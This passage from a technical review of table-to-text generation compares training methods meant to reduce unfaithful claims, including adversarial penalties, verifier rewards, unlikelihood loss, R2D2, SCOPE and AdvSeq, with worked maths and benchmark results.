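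Larger models did better within each family, but GPT-OSS 20B beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because the GPT-OSS models are newer and reason before they answer. GPT-OSS 20B's score may be too high, because it failed to complete 22 of the 100 tables and those may have been the harder ones. It also used "all" more than other quantifiers. GPT-OSS 120B completed 95 tables and used a wider range of quantifiers.

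### Tables newer than the training data

Stat-to-Text used invented tables, which no model could have seen in training. Older benchmarks such as LogicNLG have been online for years, so a model may have memorized a table, or the sentences people wrote about it, and appear to read tables better than it does.

*FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Wikipedia tables that covered events or came from pages newer than the models' training data. One set had 100 tables from February to May 2025, 73 of them about sport, with the same mix of topics as an older set drawn from LogicNLG. Another had 200 tables, split evenly between sport, politics, culture and other topics. Six open models wrote statements about the tables, and annotators marked errors in 1,000 statements from each set, written by four of the models.

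The annotators found 539 errors on the old tables, 444 on the new tables with the same topics, and 480 on the new tables with balanced topics. TAPEX-Acc, one of the entailment scores, was slightly lower for most models on the new tables with the same topics, but no model's drop was statistically significant. Several models scored significantly lower on the balanced set. When Onderková and colleagues told the models which kind of inference to make, a DeepSeek model's score fell from 84.6 to 75.2. About half of that drop came from empty outputs, which count as wrong.

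These results give no sign that memorized tables had made the models look more faithful than they were, but they don't rule it out, because the models made easier statements about the new tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D". Changing the topics had a clearer effect than using new tables, so a benchmark made up mostly of sports tables probably underestimates errors on other topics.

Models often got exact values wrong on the old tables, and on the new ones they also misunderstood what the table was about. One table listed the awards won by the film *Bird*, and a model concluded that *Bird* had won more awards than any other film at a festival. *Thesis Proposal* (Onderková, 2026) describes other problems in Wikipedia tables, including columns that mix kilograms with pounds and a referee's row among the players. The tables in Stat-to-Text have few such problems, so models may make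 more errors on real tables.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared directly

GPT-4.1 had an error in 36% of its QUINTD-1 texts, and 3.5% of GPT-OSS 120B's statements were false by the annotators' count. That doesn't make GPT-OSS 120B ten times as reliable. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, then a text with n claims contains at least one error with probability

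1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 3.5% and n = 20, this comes to 51%, so about half of GPT-OSS 120B's lists of 20 statements would contain at least one error. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult tables, but an error rate per text always depends on how many statements the text contains.

Error rates per sentence also depend on how many claims each sentence contains. "Canada won 3 gold medals and Mexico won 3" contains two claims, and only the second is false, so the error rate is 100% per sentence but 50% per claim. Studies also differ in what they count as an error. The QUINTD-1 and FreshTab figures include misleading wording and problems of style, while the Stat-to-Text figures include only false statements.

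Even within one study, the choice of measure can reverse a result. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B directly on WebNLG, without a teacher, and its weather forecasts grew from an average of 126 tokens to 767:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with an error | 99% | 96% |
| Errors per forecast | 6.1 | 16.7 |
| Errors per 100 tokens | 4.8 | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning made little difference by the first measure. It nearly tripled the errors per forecast but more than halved the errors per token. The rate per token fell mainly because the forecasts became six times as long, and the errors per forecast come closest to what a reader would notice.

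## What happened when adversarial training and a verifier reward were tried on the same task?

When Chen and colleagues introduced LogicNLG, they also ran an early direct comparison of two remedies for unsupported claims. They fine-tuned the same GPT-2 models with maximum-likelihood training, with a penalty on deliberately false sentences, and with a reward from the semantic parser behind SP-Acc. They used the same tables and metrics each time, so differences in the results should come mainly from the training objective.

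### A penalty on false sentences

The penalty method, adversarial regularization, starts from a reference sentence Y and makes a perturbed sentence, Y_adv. A script finds the entities and numbers in Y and randomly replaces them with others from the same table, so "Canada won 3 gold medals" might become "Canada won 2 gold medals". Training then maximizes

log p(Y|T) − λ × log p(Y_adv|T)

The first term raises the probability of the reference sentence, as usual. The second lowers the probability of the perturbed sentence, and λ controls how strongly it does so. Both sentences are equally good English, so the model should have to use the table to tell them apart.

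The procedure doesn't check whether the new sentence is false. If the script replaces "Colombia" with "Mexico" in "Colombia won 3 silver medals", the new sentence is true, but training still penalizes it. If there is one such sentence for each of the nine numbers in the medal table, 2 of the 18 possible nation swaps produce a true sentence.

The idea comes from visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures. These models often ignore the picture and give the most common answer, such as "tennis" to a question that begins "What sport". In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) added a second network, the adversary, which tried to predict the answer from only the main model's encoding of the question. Training reversed the sign of the adversary's gradient in the question encoder,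 which pushed the encoder to leave out information that made it possible to guess the answer without the picture. A second term in the training objective rewarded the model for being more certain with the picture than without it. On a test set whose typical answers differ from those in training, the two terms together raised one model's accuracy from 25.0% to 33.3%. On an ordinary test set, accuracy barely changed.

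The version for tables has the same aim, but it compares whole sentences instead of altering an encoding, and it has no second network. In a closer equivalent, the adversary would be a language model without access to the table.

*Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) retested the original method and found a serious side effect. Accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.7% on an older version of the altered test set, but fell from 65.8% to 46.9% on questions with the same typical answers as in training. Even on the altered test set, the gain came entirely from yes/no questions. Accuracy on open-ended questions dropped from 42.7% to 27.0%, and the model answered "beach" to a question that asked for an animal. Training had reduced the model's reliance on typical answers, but also its ability to give the kind of answer a question requires. The same method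 could do more harm to a text generator, because its language prior includes grammar.

### A reward for sentences that the parser accepts

The semantic parser's verdict on a sentence is either true or false. It jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives ordinary training no gradient to follow. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, get around the problem. They treat the text generator as a policy that chooses one token after another, and they try to maximize the average reward of the sentences it would write:

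average reward = Σ p(Y|T) × r(Y, T), summed over all sentences Y

Here r is 1 if the parser accepts the sentence and 0 if it rejects it. Because the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, the gradient of this sum is

Σ p(Y|T) × r(Y, T) × ∇ log p(Y|T)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is again an average over the model's own sentences, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The model writes a sentence, the parser judges it, and an update makes the sentence more probable if the parser accepted it. The parser itself needs no gradient.

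Take the model that has written "Canada won" and treats the numbers 0 to 3 as equally likely. Before the network converts them into probabilities, each candidate has a raw score, and the average update to that score is proportional to

p × (reward for that number − average reward)

If the verifier is perfect, only "3" earns a reward, and the average reward is 0.25. The score for "3" rises by 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, and the score for each wrong number falls by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06.

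Chen and colleagues gave each token its own reward. At each position, the model samples a token and completes the sentence greedily, and the parser's check of the whole sentence determines the token's reward. If the model samples "5" after "Colombia has", a perfect parser would reject any completion about medals. If it samples "2" and the completion is "more silver medals than Canada", the token gets a reward. The method can therefore teach a model to account for the rest of the sentence when it chooses a number. It also trains the model on its own text, which should reduce exposure bias.

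A few samples give a poor estimate of an average over all possible sentences. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2015 paper that applied policy gradients to text generation, started from a likelihood-trained model to cope with the huge number of possible sentences. It also notes that poor estimates of the average reward can slow learning. Chen and colleagues used only one completion per sampled token to save computation, and kept a maximum-likelihood term in the objective to stabilize training.

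### Small gains on the matching scores

The table also includes coarse-to-fine generation, in which the model writes a template before the sentence. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Model and training | Perplexity | BLEU-3 | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | Adv-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, likelihood | 8.8 | 12.6 | 42.1 | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| Small, adversarial | 12.1 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 68.5 | 64.7 |
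| Small, reward | 11.3 | 9.1 | 43.1 | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Small, coarse-to-fine | – | 13.3 | 42.7 | 72.2 | 64.9 |
| Medium, likelihood | 6.8 | 14.2 | 44.7 | 74.6 | 64.3 |
| Medium, adversarial | 10.1 | 10.8 | 44.1 | 73.0 | 65.4 |
| Medium, reward | 10.0 | 10.0 | 45.5 | 73.3 | 63.7 |
| Medium, coarse-to-fine | – | 14.6 | 45.3 | 76.4 | 66.0 |

Adversarial training improved only Adv-Acc, which tests whether a model ranks true sentences above false ones. The parser reward improved only SP-Acc, which is computed with the same parser. Every other score got worse for both model sizes.

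Even the reward's gains of 1.0 and 0.8 points are doubtful. They are well within what chance alone could produce, which is about 2 points if each model wrote one sentence for each of the 4,305 test examples, or somewhat less because the models described the same tables. The two verifiers' scores also moved in opposite directions. If the verifiers were as accurate on the models' sentences as on human-written pairs, the small model's one-point rise in SP-Acc would mean 5 more true sentences per hundred, while its one-point fall in NLI-Acc would mean about 3 fewer.

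Adversarial training raised the small model's log perplexity by 0.32 nats per token, or 3.5 nats over an 11-token sentence. That is much more than the 1.39 nats added by failing to read the number in "Canada finished the tournament with a total of 3 gold medals". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reference sentences, though, so it would also rise if the model had merely come to prefer other, equally good sentences.

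Human judges confirmed that fluency had suffered, as both adversarial and reward training produced more nonsense than likelihood training did. Chen and colleagues sampled 200 sentences from different models and had computer science graduate students sort them into nonsense, wrong, partly correct and correct. For example, plain GPT-2 correctly wrote that the Golden State Warriors' lowest-attendance game of a season came after their highest-attendance game. Another of its sentences about that season was fluent but wrong, because it had the team playing Seattle twice when the table lists one game. A third was nonsense, with the words "There were 4 time that was a Leading Scorer" written twice.

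Even the best model got just over 20% of its sentences right. It did best at putting events in order and comparing two entities, reasonably well at counts and superlatives, and much worse at claims that something was the "only" case.

### What the penalty does to each word

The effect of adversarial training is easiest to see word by word. For "Canada won 3 gold medals" and its perturbed copy with a 2, the objective breaks down like this:

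| Word | Contribution to the objective |
|---|---|
| Canada, won | (1 − λ) × log p(word) |
| 3 or 2 | log p("3" after "Canada won") − λ × log p("2" after "Canada won") |
| gold, medals | log p(word after the 3) − λ × log p(word after the 2) |

The words before the swap have the same context in both sentences, so the penalty cancels some or all of the bonus. These words get half their usual training weight when λ is 0.5 and none when λ is 1.

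At the swapped word, the objective correctly raises the probability of "3" and lowers that of "2". A model needs the same kind of change to improve its Adv-Acc, since the two sentences in a test pair also differ in only a few words.

The words after the swap cause the most trouble. Training makes "gold medals" less likely after "Canada won 2", although only the number is wrong. The network uses the same parameters to predict what follows the correct number, and the two contexts differ by only one token, so the change largely carries over and "gold medals" can become less likely there too. If the script also replaces the nation at the start of the sentence, nearly every word comes after a swap.

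Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed this problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains a model to favor the better of two responses. For a single pair, DPO's update points in the same direction as that of the adversarial objective with λ = 1. In a simplified model, they proved that the update barely changes the probability of the shared words before the difference, raises that of the correct word, and lowers that of the shared words after it.

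They then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the probability of the correct response rose. It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

The penalty also has no natural end point. The term log p(Y|T) can't exceed zero, but −λ × log p(Y_adv|T) keeps growing as the perturbed sentence becomes less probable. A model can go on improving its objective long after it has learned which sentence is true, for instance by making "medals" absurdly unlikely after a wrong number. (Unlikelihood training, another way to learn from false sentences, avoids this because its push fades as the wrong token becomes improbable.)

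Ranking a pair correctly also has little to do with what the model writes. Suppose the model gives the true sentence a probability of 0.002 and the false copy 0.001. It passes the Adv-Acc test, but it may write some other false sentence to which it gives a probability of 0.01.

### How much can a weak verifier teach?

The parser was right about only 60% of the sentences in the human-written pairs. Suppose it is equally accurate on true and false sentences, and that 20% of GPT-2's sentences are true. Out of 100 sentences, it accepts 12 of the 20 true ones and 32 of the 80 false ones. Only 12 of the 44 sentences that earn a reward, or 27%, are true. Better verifiers would do much better:

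| Verifier accuracy | True sentences accepted | False sentences accepted | Share of accepted sentences that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 32 | 27% |
| 65% | 13 | 28 | 32% |
| 84% | 17 | 13 | 57% |
| 95% | 19 | 4 | 83% |

The assumptions seem reasonable for the parser, since they imply an SP-Acc of 44%, close to the 42.1 and 44.7 that the likelihood-trained models scored. The entailment model, which is 65% accurate, would have been a worse source of rewards than the table suggests, because it accepted 68.7% of the small model's sentences. If 20% of the small model's sentences were true, at most 29% of the accepted ones could be true. *PLOG* (2022), which introduced a later system for the task, also describes this entailment model as overly positive. It added TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc as scores, and the 84% row roughly matches the accuracy it gives for TAPEX on TabFact's true and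 false statements.

A reward that goes mostly to false sentences can still improve a model, because 27% of the accepted sentences are true, compared with 20% of the sentences the model started out writing. If each round refitted the model perfectly to its accepted sentences, it would multiply the odds of a true sentence by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The share of true sentences would rise from 20% to 27%, then 36%, then 46%, and would pass 90% in the ninth round. With a 95% accurate verifier, it would pass 90% in the second.

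The same holds for policy gradients. In the example with four candidate numbers, the 60% parser gives an average reward of 0.6 for the right number and 0.4 for each wrong one. The score for "3" rises by 0.0375 instead of 0.1875, one fifth as much. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a change one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many samples.

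The factor of one fifth is the share of true sentences that the verifier accepts minus the share of false ones, which statisticians call Youden's J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived its role for GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

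rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

When J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and a smaller J mainly slows this down. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse. Experiments training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code showed the same switch from improving to getting worse at zero.

In a real training run, slower learning can still produce a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports results from those Python experiments at J = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The parser's J was lower, at about 0.2.

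This analysis assumes that the verifier errs at random, but a parser repeats the same mistakes. For example, many small programs run on the medal table return 3, including one that counts the nations, so false sentences containing a 3 may pass more often than others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error by training models on decimal sums with a deliberately faulty verifier. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the models stopped improving early, because by about step 50 almost every answer earned a reward, which left nothing to learn from. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output.

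GPT-2 probably did not find such a loophole. If it had, SP-Acc would have risen sharply, but the parser still rejected more than half of its sentences after training. The lack of progress more likely came from a weak and noisy training signal.

The loss of fluency is simpler to explain, since the reward does not measure fluency. The parser builds its program from names, numbers and column headers, so a garbled sentence that mentions Canada, gold and 3 may pass as easily as a well-formed one. Only the maximum-likelihood term favored good grammar.

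### Writing a template first

Chen and colleagues interpreted the drop in fluency as a sign of the problem with generating text from left to right. The evidence for this is weak, since the training objectives are enough to explain the drop. Generating words in a different order also does not by itself prevent errors, since the diffusion model that Merimi and colleagues tested still often gave wrong names.

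Coarse-to-fine generation tackles the order of writing more directly. The script replaces the names and numbers in each reference sentence with blanks, and the model learns to write this template, then a separator, then the full sentence. For the comparison between Canada and Mexico, it would write:

1. "___ obtained ___ more gold medal than ___."
2. "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico."

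The sentence is already set to compare gold medals when the model chooses "Canada". This solves only part of the problem, because the model still has to write the "1" before it has named Mexico. In the second step, the model can change the surrounding words to keep the grammar right, unlike systems that only fill in slots.

The method used ordinary maximum-likelihood training, without false sentences or a verifier, and worked better than both adversarial training and the verifier reward on most measures. It raised the small model's NLI-Acc by 3.5 points. Its Adv-Acc was slightly higher than that of adversarial training, even though adversarial training had used similar pairs. SP-Acc rose by only 0.6 points for both model sizes, less than with the parser reward. The judges found more correct and partly correct sentences and no increase in nonsense.

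Later models benefited less consistently from writing something before the sentence. *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on LoTNLG, a related task. With one example in the prompt, asking GPT-3.5 to write out its reasoning before the sentence raised its TAPEX-Acc from 71.0 to 79.4 but lowered its SP-Acc from 53.8 to 50.8. None of GPT-4's four verifier scores (SP-Acc, NLI-Acc, TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc) changed by more than two points.

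### Limits of the experiment

Even the 20% success rate is probably higher than the models would reach in normal use. Feeding GPT-2 the whole table made its output much worse, partly because long tables exceeded its input limit. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the model only the columns that the reference sentence mentioned. A user who wants a sentence about a new table has no reference sentence to select columns with.

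The tuning also favored adversarial training. For both adversarial and reward training, Chen and colleagues used Adv-Acc on validation data to set the balance between the new term and the likelihood term, and the adversarial objective closely resembles Adv-Acc. Reward training might have improved SP-Acc more if they had used SP-Acc to set its balance.

The poor result is weak evidence of how well rewards from a good verifier work, because it came from a small model, one completion per token and a parser barely better than chance. *RSAT* (2026) used newer models and an entailment-based reward on a task that requires models to cite table cells as evidence. It reports faithfulness 3.7 times as high as after supervised training alone.

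False acceptances also matter much less when the generator is stronger. If 90% of a model's sentences are true and the verifier judges 60% of both true and false sentences correctly, 93% of the sentences it accepts are true. But 86% of the sentences it rejects are true as well, so a training method that makes rejected sentences less likely would mostly be suppressing correct ones.

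## Do better-designed false examples teach a model to read the table?

The penalty that Chen and colleagues tried on LogicNLG pushed down every word of a perturbed sentence, including the harmless ones, and never stopped pushing. Nan and colleagues corrected both faults in their training method, R2D2. It takes a T5 model that has already had ordinary fine-tuning and trains it further in four steps:

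1. A named-entity recognizer, a model that finds names in text, marks the entities in a reference sentence.
2. A script replaces one of them, usually one near the end of the sentence.
3. The generator trains on both versions. In the false one, only the replaced tokens receive a penalty. The other words get ordinary maximum-likelihood training, as in a true sentence.
4. The generator also learns to detect the replacement, either by judging the whole sentence at the end or by judging each token as it comes.

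The script can replace an entity with another entry from the same column, which gives an error of the right type, or it can give the fine-tuned model the sentence up to the entity and use whatever name the model writes next. In the answer about Assyrian kings, the column method might put in Erishum I, while the model's continuation was Sargon II, who isn't in the table. The column method made 238,891 false sentences from FeTaQA's 7,325 training questions, compared with 25,313 from the model's continuations.

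### A penalty that fades

The penalty on the replaced tokens is the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed to stop models repeating themselves. (With greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in their model's text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text.) If p is the probability of a token that the model should avoid, the loss is

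−log(1 − p)

The adversarial objective on LogicNLG instead minimizes log p. Both lower p, but they push hardest at opposite ends. The push is the derivative with respect to the token's raw score, before its conversion into a probability. Since the derivative of p itself is p(1 − p), the two work out as

unlikelihood: p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

adversarial: p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

| Probability of the false token | Adversarial push | Unlikelihood push |
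|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If a model assigns 90% probability to the false claim that Canada won 2 golds, the adversarial penalty barely lowers it. At 1%, that penalty pushes the probability down at nearly full strength, while the unlikelihood loss has almost no effect.

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which derives the unlikelihood result, warns that training can become unstable when p is close to 1. Tuan and Wang (2024) give the same warning in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*. Their concern is that every other token j has its score pushed up by pⱼ × p/(1 − p), and the fraction grows without limit as p approaches 1. But the other tokens share only 1 − p of the probability, so their pushes add up to exactly p, which never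 exceeds 1 even when the loss is huge.

A more practical danger is penalizing the wrong tokens. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that unlikelihood acts most strongly on tokens the model is sure of, such as punctuation, so applying it to every token can damage basic grammar. In "Canada won 2 gold medals", "medals" is nearly certain after "gold", so a penalty on the whole sentence would affect it more than the incorrect "2". R2D2 avoids this by penalizing only the replacement.

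Tuan and Wang suggest a different penalty, ExMATE, for pairs of texts that are almost identical. It penalizes the probability itself instead of a logarithm, so the gradient with respect to a single token's logit has size p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. They tested it on dialogue, where the false examples differ from the true ones more than a sentence with one swapped name would.

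### What R2D2 improved

Nan and colleagues compared R2D2 with the same T5 model after ordinary fine-tuning only. Three people judged 200 examples from each dataset, and these are the percentages that the entailment score and the judges accepted:

| Dataset | NLI-Acc, ordinary | NLI-Acc, R2D2 | Judges, ordinary | Judges, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | 74.8 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 68.7 |
| LogicNLG | 84.1 | 85.6 | 40.7 | 41.2 |
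| ToTTo | 90.3 | 91.3 | 81.0 | 83.2 |

On FeTaQA, the share of answers with at least as many facts as the reference also rose, from 54.8% to 61.8%, so the model did not become more faithful by leaving out facts. BLEU rose by one point on FeTaQA and half a point on ToTTo. It hardly changed on LogicNLG, whereas the earlier adversarial penalty had lowered the small GPT-2's score by three points. Restricting the penalty seems to have solved the fluency problem.

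On LogicNLG, faithfulness rose by only half a point, or three of the judges' 600 verdicts. Yet SP-Acc, the semantic parser's score, rose from 46.0 to 50.8. If the parser were as accurate on these sentences as on Chen and colleagues' test pairs, that rise would mean about 24 more true sentences per hundred, but the judges found no such increase.

The model seems to have learned to take names from the table without getting better at writing true statements about them. The share of names in its sentences that appear in neither the table nor the reference fell from 11.4% to 5.8%, while the share that appear in the table but not in the reference rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. Having more table names in the sentences may also have given the parser more chances to find a program that returns true.

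R2D2 scored much higher on LogicNLG in a second human evaluation, by Zhao and colleagues. Four experts judged five statements for each of 50 tables and rated 71.5% of R2D2's statements faithful. The judges and sample differed from those in the first evaluation, and the comparison didn't include a T5 trained in the ordinary way, so the figure doesn't show how much the false examples contributed.

Nan and colleagues also ran versions of R2D2 with parts removed. Each row below, apart from the first, is an average over five runs on FeTaQA that used one, three, five, ten or all of the available column swaps per reference:

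| Added to ordinary training | NLI-Acc | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8 | 30.5 |
| Detection, whole sentence | 75.2 | 29.6 |
| Detection, each token | 75.0 | 30.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.0 | 30.9 |
| Unlikelihood and sentence detection | 77.1 | 30.9 |
| Unlikelihood and token detection | 77.3 | 31.0 |

They conclude that the best version needs both token detection and unlikelihood. But nearly all of the improvement in the average scores comes from unlikelihood, so learning to detect false names evidently did little to stop the model from writing them. One run with unlikelihood alone scored 77.93, the same as the version they chose.

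The source of the false names also mattered less than they suggest. With one false sentence per reference, column swaps and the model's own guesses gave about the same NLI-Acc. Column swaps did better mainly in runs with unlikelihood training that used many more swaps.

### False texts from a model that cannot see the table

R2D2 needs a tool that finds entities, and its swaps produce only one sort of error. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, let language models produce the errors instead, with no annotation and no entity recognizer:

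1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the training data.
2. For each table in the other half, write a false text one token at a time. With probability 1 − α, the next token comes from the fine-tuned model, which sees the table. With probability α, it comes from the original pretrained model, which sees only the words written so far.
3. Train the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference text to the false one.

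The model without the table is a pure language prior, so the false texts contain the sort of claims a model makes when it relies on language patterns alone. One ToTTo table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1, 1874. With α at 0, the text gives these facts correctly. At 0.1, it adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. At 0.5, it calls him the 7th governor and gives December 1974 as the date he took office. At 0.8, it describes a Japanese amateur astronomer's discovery, which is unrelated to the table.

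The last step uses DPO, the preference method in which Yuan and colleagues found the shared-word problem. With y⁺ for the reference, y⁻ for the false text and p₀ for the model at the start of this step, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log (p(y⁺|T) / p₀(y⁺|T)) − log (p(y⁻|T) / p₀(y⁻|T))])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far training has widened the gap between the two texts, in nats, and β is 0.1. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β × bracket), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 once the gap has grown by 30 nats, so this penalty fades as well.

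Duong and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.4 and 0.6. When α is low, the two texts are so similar that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. This fits Tuan and Wang's analysis, which predicts that DPO lowers the probability of words the two texts share as soon as the false text is less likely than the true one. When α is high, the false text is so easy to reject that the model learns almost nothing from it.

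These scores are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, first after ordinary fine-tuning on all the data and then after SCOPE. E2E is a collection of restaurant descriptions. ToTTo's test set has no public references for computing BLEU.

| Dataset | Entailment | PARENT recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 46.4 → 51.9 | 80.6 → 86.1 | – |
| E2E | 92.6 → 94.6 | 86.4 → 87.2 | 41.8 → 38.7 |
| FeTaQA | 39.1 → 43.0 | 78.7 → 83.4 | 39.7 → 39.0 |
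| WebNLG | 79.4 → 83.4 | 79.2 → 86.0 | 48.4 → 48.2 |

Duong and colleagues report gains of up to 8.2 points for PARENT and 5.5 for entailment. Their 13-billion-parameter model had larger gains in some cases, up to 9.1 and 7.7 points, although its entailment score on E2E fell from 93.4 to 91.6. Four competing methods raised entailment on ToTTo by at most 0.6 points. One of them, CLIFF, also learns from false texts, but it trains the network to give true and false texts different internal representations.

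BLEU fell by 0.2 to 4 points in eight of nine comparisons across the three models tested. This is weak evidence that the text got worse, because Merimi and colleagues saw BLEU and entailment move in opposite directions on ToTTo.

More importantly, both faithfulness scores also rise when a text covers more of the table. PARENT recall is designed to measure coverage, and the entailment score takes the lowest probability from Dušek and Kasner's two-way check, so a single omission can lower it. Some of SCOPE's improvements plainly come from added detail. For example, the ordinary model called the hurler Brian Corcoran "the championship's top scorer", while SCOPE named the championship. Other improvements correct errors. From a table that gave Ranil Wickremesinghe 48.43% of the vote, the ordinary model wrote that he had won the presidential election, while SCOPE wrote only that he had received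 that share.

The human evaluation separates the two better, because Duong and colleagues told the annotators to consider only faithfulness. Five people compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions. They preferred SCOPE's text in 40% of the pairs and the ordinary model's in 15%, and called the rest ties. A tie could mean that both texts were unfaithful, so the result shows an improvement but not how many errors remain.

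The gains were smaller when the team applied SCOPE to a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions, with entailment on ToTTo rising from 35.9 to 37.8. *RAC* (2026) extends the method beyond tables. It uses the same mixture of two models to produce unfaithful questions for a search assistant, then trains the assistant to avoid them.

### Changing the input instead of the text

While R2D2 and SCOPE alter the text and keep the table, AdvSeq alters the input and trains the model to write the same text (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Precisely the Point*). They had noticed that small changes to the input could make BART's output worse. Replacing a few words in WikiPerson's tables with close neighbors lowered BART's PARENT score by 6%.

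AdvSeq makes two kinds of change during training. The first shifts the vectors that represent tokens inside the network a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, without changing the words themselves. The second takes tokens in the table that also occur in part of the reference text and replaces them with similar tokens that lie in the direction of higher loss.

The model then has to make nearly the same predictions as before. If p is its distribution over the next token with the original input and q the one with the altered input, the added loss is

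KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

| Training on WikiPerson | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 31.3 | 56.4 |
| Altered representations | 31.2 | 56.8 |
| Replaced tokens | 30.0 | 56.9 |
| Both | 30.4 | 57.3 |

A gain of 0.9 points is small, but two annotators who compared 100 texts rated AdvSeq's output more faithful than BART's in 40% of cases and less faithful in 19%. Training AdvSeq takes about four times as much computation.

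The method assumes that the changes preserve meaning, which is risky for tables, because changing a cell usually means the sentence should change too. Wu and colleagues replace words only with similar ones, but these can still change a fact. In one of their examples, they changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" in a news report and counted BART's summary, which began "Two aeroplanes have crashed", as a failure. BART invented the detail that one plane landed on its roof, but the plural came from the altered report. When they replaced every table value that the reference mentions, the PARENT score dropped back to 56.6, barely above ordinary BART's.

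AdvSeq also doesn't train the model to reject false claims. On a dialogue task, it made faithful replies more probable but left contradictory ones about as probable as before. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training only on consistent examples. Song and colleagues' altered inputs for distillation avoid the first problem, because the teacher writes a new text for each one.

### When the false example is true

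Swapping names in a comparison often produces another true sentence, which rarely happens when nations are swapped in copied medal counts. Nan and colleagues illustrate this with the women's figure skating results from the 1964 Winter Olympics, which rank 30 skaters. Regine Heitzer came second and Petra Burka third, so "Regine Heitzer outranked Petra Burka" is true. If a script replaces Burka with each of the other 29 names in turn, the sentence stays true 27 times. It becomes false only with Sjoukje Dijkstra, who won, or with Heitzer herself. Training that penalizes all 29 names alike teaches the model almost nothing about rank.

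They suspect this is why R2D2 gained so little on LogicNLG, where many sentences compare entries in one column. They propose swapping whole facts instead of names, but that would require a system that can reliably extract facts on any subject.

Mislabeled pairs can make a model worse. *ALLaM* (2024), which describes an Arabic and English language model, reports that a few moderately noisy pairs caused early versions trained with DPO to repeat themselves or write incoherent text. The developers then switched to pairs that people had verified.

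*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) automates the check. It measures the factual accuracy of the rejected answer and reverses the pair if that answer is correct. The method is meant for teaching models new facts from documents, but the same idea suits tables. In the skater example, a program can tell whether a swap produced a false sentence by comparing two ranks, if it can work out that "outranked" refers to the rank column.

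SCOPE reduces the risk that a supposedly false example is actually faithful to the table, without checking each example. At α = 0.5, about half the tokens come from a model that doesn't receive the table as input, so an entirely faithful text is unlikely. Such texts would be common at α = 0.1, which is another reason to avoid low values.

Another option is to train on errors the model makes on its own. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) does this for summaries of patient records. The model writes several summaries, and a verifier scores the claims in each. Two summaries become a training pair only if their scores differ enough and they contain similar numbers of claims. Without the second condition, the model could learn to avoid errors by writing shorter summaries. The accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy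 of the verifier.

### Swapped names and false comparisons

R2D2 makes its false sentences by replacing entities, so they never turn "more" into "less" or "highest" into "second-highest". A model trained on them can learn to avoid wrong names and still make wrong comparisons. Given a table of golfers' earnings, R2D2 wrote that Bruce Fleisher had the highest earnings, with 13,990,356. The table, which Zhao and colleagues print, gives that figure for Fleisher but shows three players who earned more. On ToTTo, about 17% of R2D2's sentences were still unfaithful, although its choice of names had hardly changed. Nan and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors are wrong relations between correct names.

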